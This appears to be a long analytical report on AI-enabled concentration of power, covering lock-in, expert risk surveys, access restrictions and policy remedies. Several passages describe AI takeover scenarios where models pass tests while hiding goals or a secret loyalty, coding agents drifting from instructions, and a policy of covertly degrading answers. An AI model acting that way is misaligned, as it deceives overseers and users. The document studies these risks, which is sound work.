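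European law also forbids agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows why regulators distrust rivals who agree on how fast to innovate, even though AI companies say they want to hold back a dangerous technology rather than one that would protect the public, as the carmakers did.

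Each company can legally slow down on its own, and the companies can lobby together for legislation that sets limits for everyone. They can usually also do joint safety research or write common technical standards, as long as these don't become a cover for fixing prices or shutting out competitors.

Another route is the US Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Such an agreement would solve the companies' legal problem, but it would also give the president a say in which of them slowed down and on what terms.

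## Could concentrated control become permanent?

A president who gained a say over which AI companies slowed down would eventually leave office, and Congress or the next president could undo the arrangement. Extreme power concentration would do far more harm if nobody could ever undo it. The evidence that lock-in can be hard to escape is very different from the evidence that it might be permanent.

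### When leaving is expensive

Most technology lock-in comes from the cost of switching. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, notes that infrastructure and supply chains are hard to change once they exist, and that institutions and habits of thought form around them. A public agency that leaves a supplier has to convert files, retrain staff and perhaps pay to end a contract. If that would cost $50 million and the agency plans ten years ahead, the supplier can charge almost $5 million a year more than a rival without losing the contract.

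Munich's city council decided in 2003 to move about 14,000 computers from Microsoft Windows to Linux, a free operating system. Many of the city's programs and document templates worked only with Microsoft's software, so the move took about ten years. The city did end its dependence on Microsoft, but in 2017 a later council voted to go back to Windows.

Two US agencies also returned to Anthropic within weeks of Trump's ban on using the company, and began deploying a newer model. Common file formats, short contracts and a second supplier would make this kind of dependence easier to escape.

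### How AI might make control permanent

No modern dictatorship has come close to being permanent. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They focus on whether people could build such an institution and say much less about whether anyone would.

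The founders' goals would first have to survive intact. A written constitution leaves gaps because its writers can't foresee every new technology, and nobody can consult them after they die. An AI could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the founders, and their successors could start up the same AI centuries later to ask what the founders would have wanted. Computers can also keep several copies of the data and correct errors by going with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about something, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Storing the copies on different continents would protect them from anything short of a worldwide disaster.

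The institution would then need AI to carry out those goals faithfully. An AI that keeps learning might gradually drift from them, so the institution could regularly reset it to a tested state and have fresher copies supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, it could start several copies of the original AI, brief each differently and compare their answers. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, likens consulting these copies to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

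Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme version in which one AI watches each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times world GDP. But computing prices have fallen between 6- and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

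Each part of the argument removes something that has ended or changed past regimes:

| Past source of change | How AI could remove it | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | An AI that doesn't age pursues the ruler's goals, or new medicine keeps the ruler alive | The goals stay the same |
| Defection by soldiers and officials | Loyal AI does their jobs | Nobody tampers with its loyalty |
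| Revolt | Strikes lose their force, and AI detects plots early | The regime has far more force than its people |
| Outside rivals | One power dominates the world, or defence becomes much easier than attack | No rival catches up or finds a new way to attack |

Removing only one threat to a dictatorship would do little to prolong it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators didn't age, presumably because something else would soon end most dictatorships anyway. To make control permanent, AI would have to deal with all the threats at once.

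Control could still become permanent gradually. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", where rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If they had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, they would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead halved with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have an 81% chance of never losing power. Rulers could therefore keep power permanently without perfect security at the start, but only if the risk of losing it kept falling quickly enough from one period to the next.

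### Would the AI stay loyal?

Keeping extra copies protects data from damage, but it doesn't stop an AI from changing its goals because of something it learns. A majority vote among the copies helps only when they make different mistakes. If they all find the same argument convincing, they will all change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a cautious institution could keep its AI away from such arguments, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. Only an institution without serious rivals could safely do that.

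Current AI systems do drift from their instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models that write software and found that they readily broke instructions that conflicted with strongly held values, such as privacy and security, but were much less likely to abandon those values. Violations also tended to increase as an agent worked, particularly under pressure, so checking its behaviour at the start was not enough. An AI that strongly valued privacy might therefore be unreliable for secret police work. But a ruler who controlled its training could try to give it other values, and frequent resets would remove any drift that had built up during its work.

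Preserving a goal is harder when AI builds its own replacements. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could assure other countries that its AI won't be used against their sovereignty. It discusses AI that refuses to help build any successor without the same guarantee, but warns that making this work over many generations would presumably be even harder than controlling one system. If each new generation had a 99.9% chance of preserving the guarantee, the chance that it survived 1,000 generations would be about 37%. An institution could improve those odds by checking each new AI against the original, or by refusing to build new ones.

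The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality produces stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. He adds that software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". Much of that rot happens because people keep modifying programs and the systems around them. A regime could prevent this by freezing its technology, but it would first need to be safe from competitors.

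*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because a dictator can't frighten an AI into obedience and because AI would leave many citizens unemployed and resentful. The point about fear matters less if the dictator can reliably choose the AI's goals. A dictator who wrongly believed they could do this would have replaced human supporters with something impossible to discipline. That would do little to protect the public, though. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if nobody solves alignment, misaligned AI will probably end up in charge.

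### Would the rulers stay united and unchallenged?

Loyal AI also doesn't settle who gets to command it. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists palace coups and the breakdown of a ruler's coalition among the main internal threats to non-democratic regimes. AI could remove the need for a large coalition, but a council of nine executives and officials could still quarrel over money, succession or what orders to give the AI.

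The rulers could try to settle such quarrels in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI might let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. Nine rulers could then build an AI to enforce a compromise that none of them could later break. But they would first have to agree on the compromise, and each would have a strong reason to tamper with the AI before enforcement began.

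Rulers might also not want to bind themselves. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise. If the rulers kept the power to revise those goals, the system would be only as stable as their own views. MacAskill doesn't find this very reassuring, because a dictator would never have to listen to opposing arguments and might live indefinitely.

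Permanent control over the world also requires that no outsider can overturn it. MacAskill says this could happen if one power dominated everyone else, or if defence became so much easier than attack that each power kept whatever it already had. Castles and trenches once gave defenders such an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways round them. MacAskill suspects that distant star systems might be easy to defend indefinitely, in which case the first groups to settle them could keep them.

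Hanson thinks no single power is likely to get far enough ahead to impose its values everywhere. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to limit competition, perhaps to give humanity time to reflect, could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. This objection also applies to a centralised AI project, because its founders might intend it to be temporary but their successors might disagree.

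Estimates of the overall chance are low but rough. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* puts the risk over roughly the next century below 1%, partly because it estimates that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to use it to rule permanently would have only a 5% chance of success. The economist Bryan Caplan has estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

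MacAskill thinks events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have lasting effects, but he includes outcomes much milder than permanent control, such as one country rather than another becoming dominant and shaping what comes after. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his own argument that this century could be the most important in history.

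### Would a company's rule last longer than a state's?

Finnveden and colleagues assume that an institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. A company would start far from that. It owns its data centres only because courts recognise its property, it needs permits and power lines, and officials can cut off its chips. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department.

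Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) asks who might become a de facto world government if an intelligence explosion put one AI project far ahead. It considers a private company the least likely candidate, because the company's own government has much more force and can monitor the company and take it over. Companies also lack tested rules for governing people. By default, their AI would answer to the chief executive or to a governance system that ultimately represents the largest shareholders.

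MacAskill has compared the power that companies might gain through AI to that of the East India Company, which in effect ruled large parts of India. Its history shows that a state can end a company's rule without returning power to the people who lived under it. The company had its own army, but it held its powers under a charter from the British state. After a huge rebellion in 1857, Parliament transferred the company's Indian territories to the Crown. This ended about a century of private rule, but India did not become independent for another 89 years.

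Companies have some advantages in keeping control. An American president can normally serve only eight years, while Mark Zuckerberg can control Meta for as long as he keeps his shares. A company can also move some of its work abroad if a government becomes hostile. But these advantages depend on laws that legislators can change, so private control can last a long time without being permanent.

Space might make a company more independent of government. A Forethought podcast discusses how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, launches Starship from its own site in Texas. But each flight needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, so officials could ground the rocket if SpaceX tried to use its lead in launch capacity against the government.

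A company could stop depending on the state if its AI came to run the courts, the power grid and the army, but the company would then effectively be the state. Control shared by officials and companies might last longer than control by either alone, because the officials would supply legal authority and force while the companies supplied the AI. However, the two groups would also have a reason to fight each other for control.

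### Why permanence matters so much

The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, before a Vietnamese invasion drove it from power. A regime that nobody could remove might go on doing harm for thousands of years. But 80,000 Hours notes that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech, though some might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. Even under mild rulers, people would have no way to correct a serious mistake.

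Tyranny could last so long that even a small chance of a very long one can dominate the expected number of years under it. A 50% chance of 20 years of tyranny amounts to 10 expected years, while a 0.1% chance of a million years amounts to 1,000. If the true probability of the million-year case were 0.0001%, it would add only one expected year. Ranking the danger this way therefore relies heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate well.

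Evidence of ordinary vendor lock-in does little to improve that estimate. Munich could leave Microsoft and return because the council, its voters and other software suppliers remained independent of the company. If more public agencies came to depend on one AI model, leaving it would become more expensive, and officials might find it harder to resist a power grab. But that dependence wouldn't show that the resulting regime could last forever. Better evidence would be AI that kept the same goals through many generations of successors without human correction, or an army and economy that could run without human cooperation.

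## How does this risk compare with misalignment and misuse?

People living under a dictatorship might eventually overthrow it, but nobody could undo the harm if a misaligned AI killed everyone. Besides reversibility, it matters how likely each danger is, how much harm it would do, and how many people are already working to prevent it. Human extinction may be unlikely, for instance, but it would do far more harm than AI-assisted fraud, which is already common but survivable.

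### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The results came out in June 2026.

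Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that a risk might cause by September 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Substantial harm, the middle level, includes 1 to 99 deaths. Severe harm includes up to a million deaths, or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts answered twice, first assuming that governments and organisations do nothing new about AI, and then assuming that they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

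| Risk | Mean severity with no new measures | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | at most 3.44 | about 17% | 9% |
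| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

Pragmatic measures lowered the mean severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, which would leave power centralisation at about 3.

Two experts can give the same mean severity but different chances of catastrophe. One might split 100 points evenly between substantial and severe harm, which averages 3.5 with no chance of catastrophe. Another might put 25 points on each level from minor to catastrophic, which also averages 3.5 but includes a 25% chance of catastrophe. The column showing the chance of catastrophe is therefore more useful for readers worried about extreme outcomes.

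These experts did not regard concentrated power as a minor worry. But the intervals overlap so much that another panel could easily have ranked the five risks differently. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, and people may specialise in whatever worries them most. Eighty people claimed expertise in power centralisation and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals.

A separate question partly avoids that problem because it let all the experts choose the risks that concerned them most, up to three of the 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Power centralisation came second with 23.5%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities.

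The experts also seemed to find concentrated power harder to prevent than racing. They estimated that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by about two fifths, compared with nearly three fifths for competitive dynamics. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes one expert who called concentrated power stubbornly persistent because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". The researchers did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

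### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The 18% for power centralisation is not an estimate of the chance of extreme power concentration, because the study's definition also covers unequal benefits from AI and growing inequality. Some experts plainly had these in mind. One pointed out that the ten largest companies, most of them now AI companies, make up 38% of the S&P 500 share index. Another expected big companies to squeeze out new AI labs and wipe out the money invested in them.

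The study sets a very high bar for political catastrophe. On its scale, an authoritarian takeover is severe, and only a global collapse of democracy or "authoritarian lock-in" is catastrophic. A coup in one large country would therefore not count as a political catastrophe unless the new regime became entrenched.

The top level's threshold for financial harm, $100 billion, is much lower than its threshold of a million deaths. US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths is equivalent to over $10 trillion, at least a hundred times the financial threshold. A risk that mostly costs money can therefore reach the top level far more easily than one that mostly kills people. The researchers had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some risks exceed that amount in an ordinary year. They also suggest that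 authoritarian lock-in might belong in the same category as harms that kill more than 100 million people.

Some of the labels are misleading too. "Competitive dynamics" means racing that leads developers or states to release unsafe, error-prone AI, so its 16.6% doesn't measure whether racing leaves fewer people in control. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons".

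For that reason, the chances can't be combined as if the risks were independent. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The researchers warn against this kind of inference because the risks are probably correlated, and they didn't ask the experts for a combined estimate.

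All these figures are people's beliefs, and experts on a danger tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. Many of the panel's members may have volunteered because they were worried about AI. The survey ended in November 2025, before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so the same experts might give different answers now.

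It is also unclear how much AI adds to each risk. In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would not change much, AI might have become associated with dangers that already existed. The question is worth asking about power centralisation because wealth and political power can become concentrated without AI, whereas the danger of an AI pursuing its own goals comes from AI itself.

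The study can't show which danger is worst at the extreme, because a million deaths and a threat to humanity's existence both count as level 5. Its five-year horizon also leaves out most of the harm from a regime that lasts for centuries. The study is good evidence that specialists consider concentrated power about as serious a risk as misalignment over the next few years, but it doesn't settle which matters more in the long run.

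### Replacing the rogue AI with a person

Tom Davidson compares AI takeover to a power grab by people. In a typical takeover story, a company automates its research and its AI becomes far more capable than everyone else's. The government and the army adopt it. The AI passes every test while hiding goals that nobody intended, and once its copies control enough weapons and computers, they act together.

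The story of an AI takeover barely changes if a human commands the AI. Copies of the AI still pass the tests and wait until they control enough to take over, but they hide a loyalty to the company's chief executive instead of goals of their own. Other people might not be able to tell the difference until the end. 80,000 Hours argues that some of the things that would let misaligned AI seize power would also help the people who control AI to do so. It gives audits for hidden goals as an example of a defence against both.

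A misaligned AI could take over even if everyone at the company acted in good faith, so choosing trustworthy executives does much less to prevent an AI takeover than a human power grab. A power grab needs somebody who wants power and is willing to break the law, and that person may fear prison, change their mind or confide in a colleague who goes to the press.

In other respects, people have the advantage over a misaligned AI. An executive could cancel an audit, dismiss the auditors or give them a different model to test. A president might not need to hide anything, because soldiers and officials already expect to follow presidential orders. A misaligned AI would have to acquire the access that these people already have. People who discovered its aims would probably unite against it, whereas a president who seized power could count on at least some supporters.

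A takeover by people could also turn out less bad than one by a misaligned AI. Rulers normally want other people alive, if only as subjects and admirers, and most have families and friends. An AI with unintended goals might have no such reason to spare anyone. 80,000 Hours points out that AI could make even politically powerless people better off than the richest are today, if their rulers allowed it. Most people would prefer that to extinction, although the rulers could later take those benefits away.

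A power grab could also turn into an AI takeover. Suppose a general used seemingly obedient AI to seize a country and replace everyone who might resist. If the AI then turned out to have other goals, the general would already have removed the people who could have stopped it.

### Does better alignment make a power grab easier?

If alignment research only makes AI reliably obey whoever is in charge, it removes the danger of AI takeover but also gives a would-be dictator a more dependable tool. It would also weaken the fear of misalignment, and that fear currently offers some protection against coups. 80,000 Hours adds that the fear could slow AI's spread through the economy, which would leave people with more of their economic power.

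An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose one leader has access to AI powerful enough to take over a country. There is a 30% chance that the AI is misaligned, and a misaligned AI takes over half the time. If the AI is obedient, there is a 20% chance that the leader tries to seize power, and half of such attempts succeed. AI takeover then has a 15% chance (30% × 50%) and a power grab has a 7% chance (70% × 20% × 50%). The table changes these numbers, all of them made up:

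| Case | Chance that AI is misaligned | Chance that a leader with obedient AI tries | Chance that the attempt succeeds | AI takeover | Power grab | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 20% | 50% | 15% | 7% | 22% |
| Better alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| Better alignment makes leaders bolder | 10% | 40% | 50% | 5% | 18% | 23% |
| Leaders are bolder, but AI usually refuses illegal orders | 10% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 3.6% | 8.6% |

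Better alignment alone makes a power grab slightly more likely, because AI obeys more often, but it cuts the total risk a lot. If leaders also become twice as willing to attempt one, the total risk ends up slightly higher than at the start. With these numbers, better alignment stops being worthwhile once the chance that a leader attempts a power grab exceeds about 38%.

That comparison treats the two outcomes as equally bad. If a dictatorship were only half as bad as an AI takeover, better alignment would reduce the total harm from 18.5 to 14, on a scale where 100 is a certain takeover, even if it made leaders bolder. People who expect AI takeover to kill everyone therefore have good reason to want better alignment, even if it encourages some would-be dictators.

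The example probably understates the danger from bold leaders because it leaves out those who try to seize power with AI that only seems obedient. Their attempts could make an AI takeover more likely by giving the AI weapons.

The last row shows why it matters what AI is aligned to. AI that refuses illegal orders from anyone, including its owner, protects against both dangers. But many customers and armies will want AI that simply does as they ask, so developers may face commercial pressure to build this more dangerous kind.

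Concentrated power could reduce other risks, partly by removing the competitive pressure to neglect safety. 80,000 Hours notes that if one country held all the power, great powers could no longer go to war with each other, and if only one group had dangerous AI, far fewer people could use it to make biological weapons.

However, the struggle to gain that much power could itself be very dangerous, and might even include a pre-emptive attack. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentrated power would make the other risks from AI better or worse overall. That uncertainty is a weak reason to give anyone so much power, particularly since safety rules and international agreements might reduce the same risks without concentrating it.

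### Keeping dangerous AI from the public

Misuse creates a more direct conflict, because the simplest way to keep a dangerous model from criminals is to withhold it from almost everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company offered the model to organisations that run important software and computer systems, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first.

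Anthropic later made this a regular arrangement with two versions of the same model. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), it said Fable is available to everyone but has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

There is a good case for restricting access in this way. An attacker needs to find only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to find and fix all the serious ones, and hospitals and power companies need time to update their computers. Suppose one user in a million would use a hacking model for a serious attack. A public service with 100 million users would have about 100 attackers, while a programme with 10,000 vetted users would probably have none. The company can also widen access later, but it can't recall a model once the weights are public.

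The arrangement is also much less restrictive than keeping the whole model secret. A teacher or an accountant can get almost everything useful from Fable. Smaller firms benefit when the makers of widely used software fix it, even if those firms never get access to Mythos.

But restricting access to Mythos gives Anthropic, a private company, the power to decide who can defend themselves. A small country's tax office might need the model as badly as a large American bank, and Anthropic decides which of them to trust with it. Hacking is also one of the abilities that would matter most in a conflict between a company and a state. Even if Anthropic chooses every customer fairly, it still has full access itself and doesn't need anyone's approval.

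In the July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he objects that a few private companies, in the name of safety, are coming to decide who can work on the most advanced AI and which research they can do.

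Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen the model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski thinks the real problem was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

That policy is weak evidence against restricting hacking tools, since training a competing model isn't a cyberattack. But it shows how a company that controls access for safety reasons could also use that control against competitors. Users might not notice, because slightly worse answers look much like ordinary mistakes.

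Konwinski also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe. Medicine, aviation and engineering improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and Konwinski wants far more researchers to be able to do the same with AI. This is a strong argument for letting outside researchers study advanced models, but a weaker one for releasing the models to everyone. Engineers and regulators learned much of what they know about aviation safety from crashes that each killed hundreds of people at most. An engineered pandemic could kill far more, and society might not be able to learn from the first one in the same way.

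The essay's comparison with the internet has a similar weakness. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that any network could use, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it, which allowed industries to develop without a gatekeeper. But unlike a protocol, an openly available AI model could find flaws in a hospital's computers for anyone who asks. Konwinski is not calling for unconditional openness, and giving vetted access to many independent researchers would address much of this concern.

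The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, however quickly it improves. They would put most defences against misuse where the harm happens. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can filter out scams. They warn that limiting advanced AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power, and that a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone who relied on it.

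Mythos is a difficult case for their argument because a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital straight away, even if the hospital may take years to adopt AI itself. The rapid improvement in models since they wrote doesn't refute their argument, which was mainly about how quickly society changes. They also expected AI to help defenders find flaws. Project Glasswing supports that view, but it relied on giving defenders access before anyone else.

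The disagreement is partly about time. Open models have recently been between four and ten months behind the best public ones, so restricting a model gives defenders a head start of months rather than years. If rivals keep catching up, the company's advantage is similarly short. But each new model starts another period of exclusive access, so a country that always receives the best defensive AI six months late is always vulnerable.

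### Which danger should come first?

80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover as the most pressing problem, but also puts extreme power concentration in its highest category. The main argument for that order is that extinction would end any possibility of recovery, whereas people living under a dictatorship might eventually regain their freedom, perhaps because the rulers quarrel or their AI fails. Catastrophic misuse, such as releasing an engineered virus, would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, though in the worst case it could also cause extinction.

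This argument is weaker than it first seems, because AI takeover doesn't necessarily mean extinction and a dictatorship might never end. If misaligned AI left people alive but powerless, they would live much as they would under a permanent human regime. The argument is strongest for someone who thinks misaligned AI would probably kill everyone and most dictators would eventually fall. Someone who believes the opposite on both points should rank concentrated power first.

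The case for giving concentrated power as much attention as misalignment and misuse rests more on its neglect. The leading developers employ teams of researchers to work on misalignment, and police forces and security services already try to stop hackers and terrorists. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants for work on AI-enabled power concentration, a $4 million programme.

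Incentives may keep the risk of concentrated power neglected. A company loses customers if its AI disobeys them, and it risks lawsuits if its AI helps a terrorist. Its executives have no similar commercial reason to limit their own power, and neither do presidents. Work on this risk therefore depends more on people outside the organisations that might gain power.

When someone chooses which risk to work on, how neglected a risk is can matter more than how likely it is. Suppose AI takeover is twice as likely as extreme power concentration and equally bad, but has forty times as many people working on it. If each doubling of the workforce removes the same share of a risk, one more person would do twenty times as much good working on power concentration as on takeover. These numbers are invented, and the advantage would disappear if progress on power concentration were twenty times harder.

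This risk might be harder to address than misalignment or misuse, since 80,000 Hours says that nobody knows yet what works and that clumsy efforts could make matters worse. It advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, though it thinks this work is probably the best option for people who are well placed to do it. A simple ranking of dangers doesn't capture this, because even one of the world's most important problems can be a bad choice for someone without the right skills.

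Other critics think attention to superintelligence distracts from the power that technology companies already have. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on imaginary dangers and overlooked existing ones, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. The AI Now Institute has criticised talk of artificial general intelligence as a mythology that helps companies avoid scrutiny.

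These critics have a point about who benefits. A company that warns that its product is terrifyingly powerful is also advertising it, and may persuade officials that only a few responsible firms should be allowed to build such products. People can object to one supplier controlling a government's computers without believing in superintelligence. Legislators have also used the race towards more powerful AI as a reason to delay rules for the AI people use now.

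But a claim that benefits a company can still be true, and AI has advanced a lot since 2023. The critics' concerns also overlap with those of people who fear a takeover, because a company that already escapes oversight is in a better position to abuse more powerful AI later. Both groups could support outside audits and limits on secret government contracts, but would disagree about restricting access to models.

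*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not test whether warnings about the future divert legislators' time or donors' money, which are more limited than readers' capacity for worry.

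## Which measures would spread power, and what do they risk?

Legislators who want to address concentrated power have many proposals to choose from. Most would weaken AI companies by strengthening someone else, so who gains power matters as well as whether the measure works.

| Measure | Step it would block | Who might gain power instead |
|---|---|---|
| Selling every internal model | One company's decisive lead | Criminals and hostile states, if anyone can buy |
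| Open weights and public computing | Too few developers | Anyone with enough chips, or the body that shares out computing time |
| AI that obeys the law | Control of AI becoming political control | Whoever makes and interprets the law |
| Audits and whistleblower protection | Control of AI becoming political control | Whoever chooses the auditors |
| Competition policy | Too few developers | Officials who choose the targets, and foreign rivals |
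| Public ownership | Governments failing to restrain companies | Whoever casts the public's votes |

None of these measures deals directly with the risk that a group could keep power permanently. They would have to work before anyone gained control, because a group that already ran the country could repeal them.

### Selling the models that companies keep to themselves

Cotra would make companies sell any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they comply. Rivals could then use the same AI to speed up their own research, and a government could use it to inspect the company's systems. A leading company that had to sell each model from the first day would still have its chips and its knowledge of how to build the next one, but it would no longer be the only one using its best AI.

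The rule would need a lot of detail to work. A company could set a price that no customer would pay, or serve customers with a tenth of its chips and do research with the rest. The rule would also need an exception for running new models to test their safety, and a company could describe much of its research as safety testing.

Some models are also too dangerous to sell to anyone who can pay. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to choose in April between selling Claude Mythos Preview to the public, criminals included, and not using it at all. Forethought suggests a compromise in which access depends on what the AI can do:

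| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | At first only people who secure critical systems, then more users |
| Doing AI research | The company's employees and outside auditors |
| Planning strategy | Usually the public, and otherwise at least auditors, board members, all political parties and foreign governments |

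On this view, AI is most dangerous when only one user has access to it. Extending access to several users makes a coup much harder, but opening it to everyone after that mostly adds misuse.

Under vetted access, someone hired to find flaws in a power company's software could keep one secret and exploit it later, so Forethought wants several people to watch the work. Whoever decides who gets access could also exclude a competitor or an opposition party.

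Legislators would gain little from access without staff who can use it. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

### Open weights and public computing

Open weights spread access more widely, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If a tax office runs one on its own computers, neither a chief executive nor a commerce secretary can switch it off.

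Open weights would do less to stop a sudden lead, because being a few months behind would matter far more once the leader had automated its research. They also conflict with efforts to build AI that refuses illegal orders, because a hacker or a general planning a coup could download a model and train the refusals out of it.

Most universities can't afford frontier AI research. Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which public and charitable money would pay for frontier-scale computing that scientists could use without joining a private lab. Konwinski accepts that the commons would have less money than the largest companies, but hopes that scarcity would lead its researchers to find methods the companies overlook.

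Public supercomputers have been far smaller than private ones. Isambard-AI, which the United Kingdom opened in 2025, has about 5,400 advanced chips, whereas xAI's site in Memphis had about 200,000 that year. Isambard is too small to train a rival to Claude, but it is big enough for researchers to study open models and develop better audits. A much bigger public machine would give its owner some power too, because a government could reserve computing time for universities that didn't criticise it.

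### AI that obeys the law rather than its owner

Wider access limits how far ahead one group can get. Cotra and Forethought would also have companies train AI to follow the law even when its owner objects. If that worked, AI that replaced an army's soldiers would refuse to take part in a coup, as human soldiers might.

Laws are often unclear, though, and both sides in a crisis will say they are acting legally. Two federal courts took about six months to rule on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and reached different results, while an AI ordered to arrest legislators might have only minutes to decide whether the order was legal. Forethought adds that some steps towards a coup may be legal, such as giving a model a hidden loyalty, so the rules would have to forbid them separately. If the rules were too cautious, they would also make AI less useful and give a leader an excuse to remove them.

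Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule for weapons: fully autonomous ones would never fire on the country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with an uprising. A drone could follow that rule without settling a constitutional argument, though it would still have to tell citizens from invaders.

AI that follows the law gives more power to whoever makes the laws. That tradeoff is worth making in a democracy with working courts, but not under a government that has made criticism a crime. In the United States in the 1850s, such AI would have helped return people who had escaped from slavery, as the Fugitive Slave Act required.

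### What developers have promised

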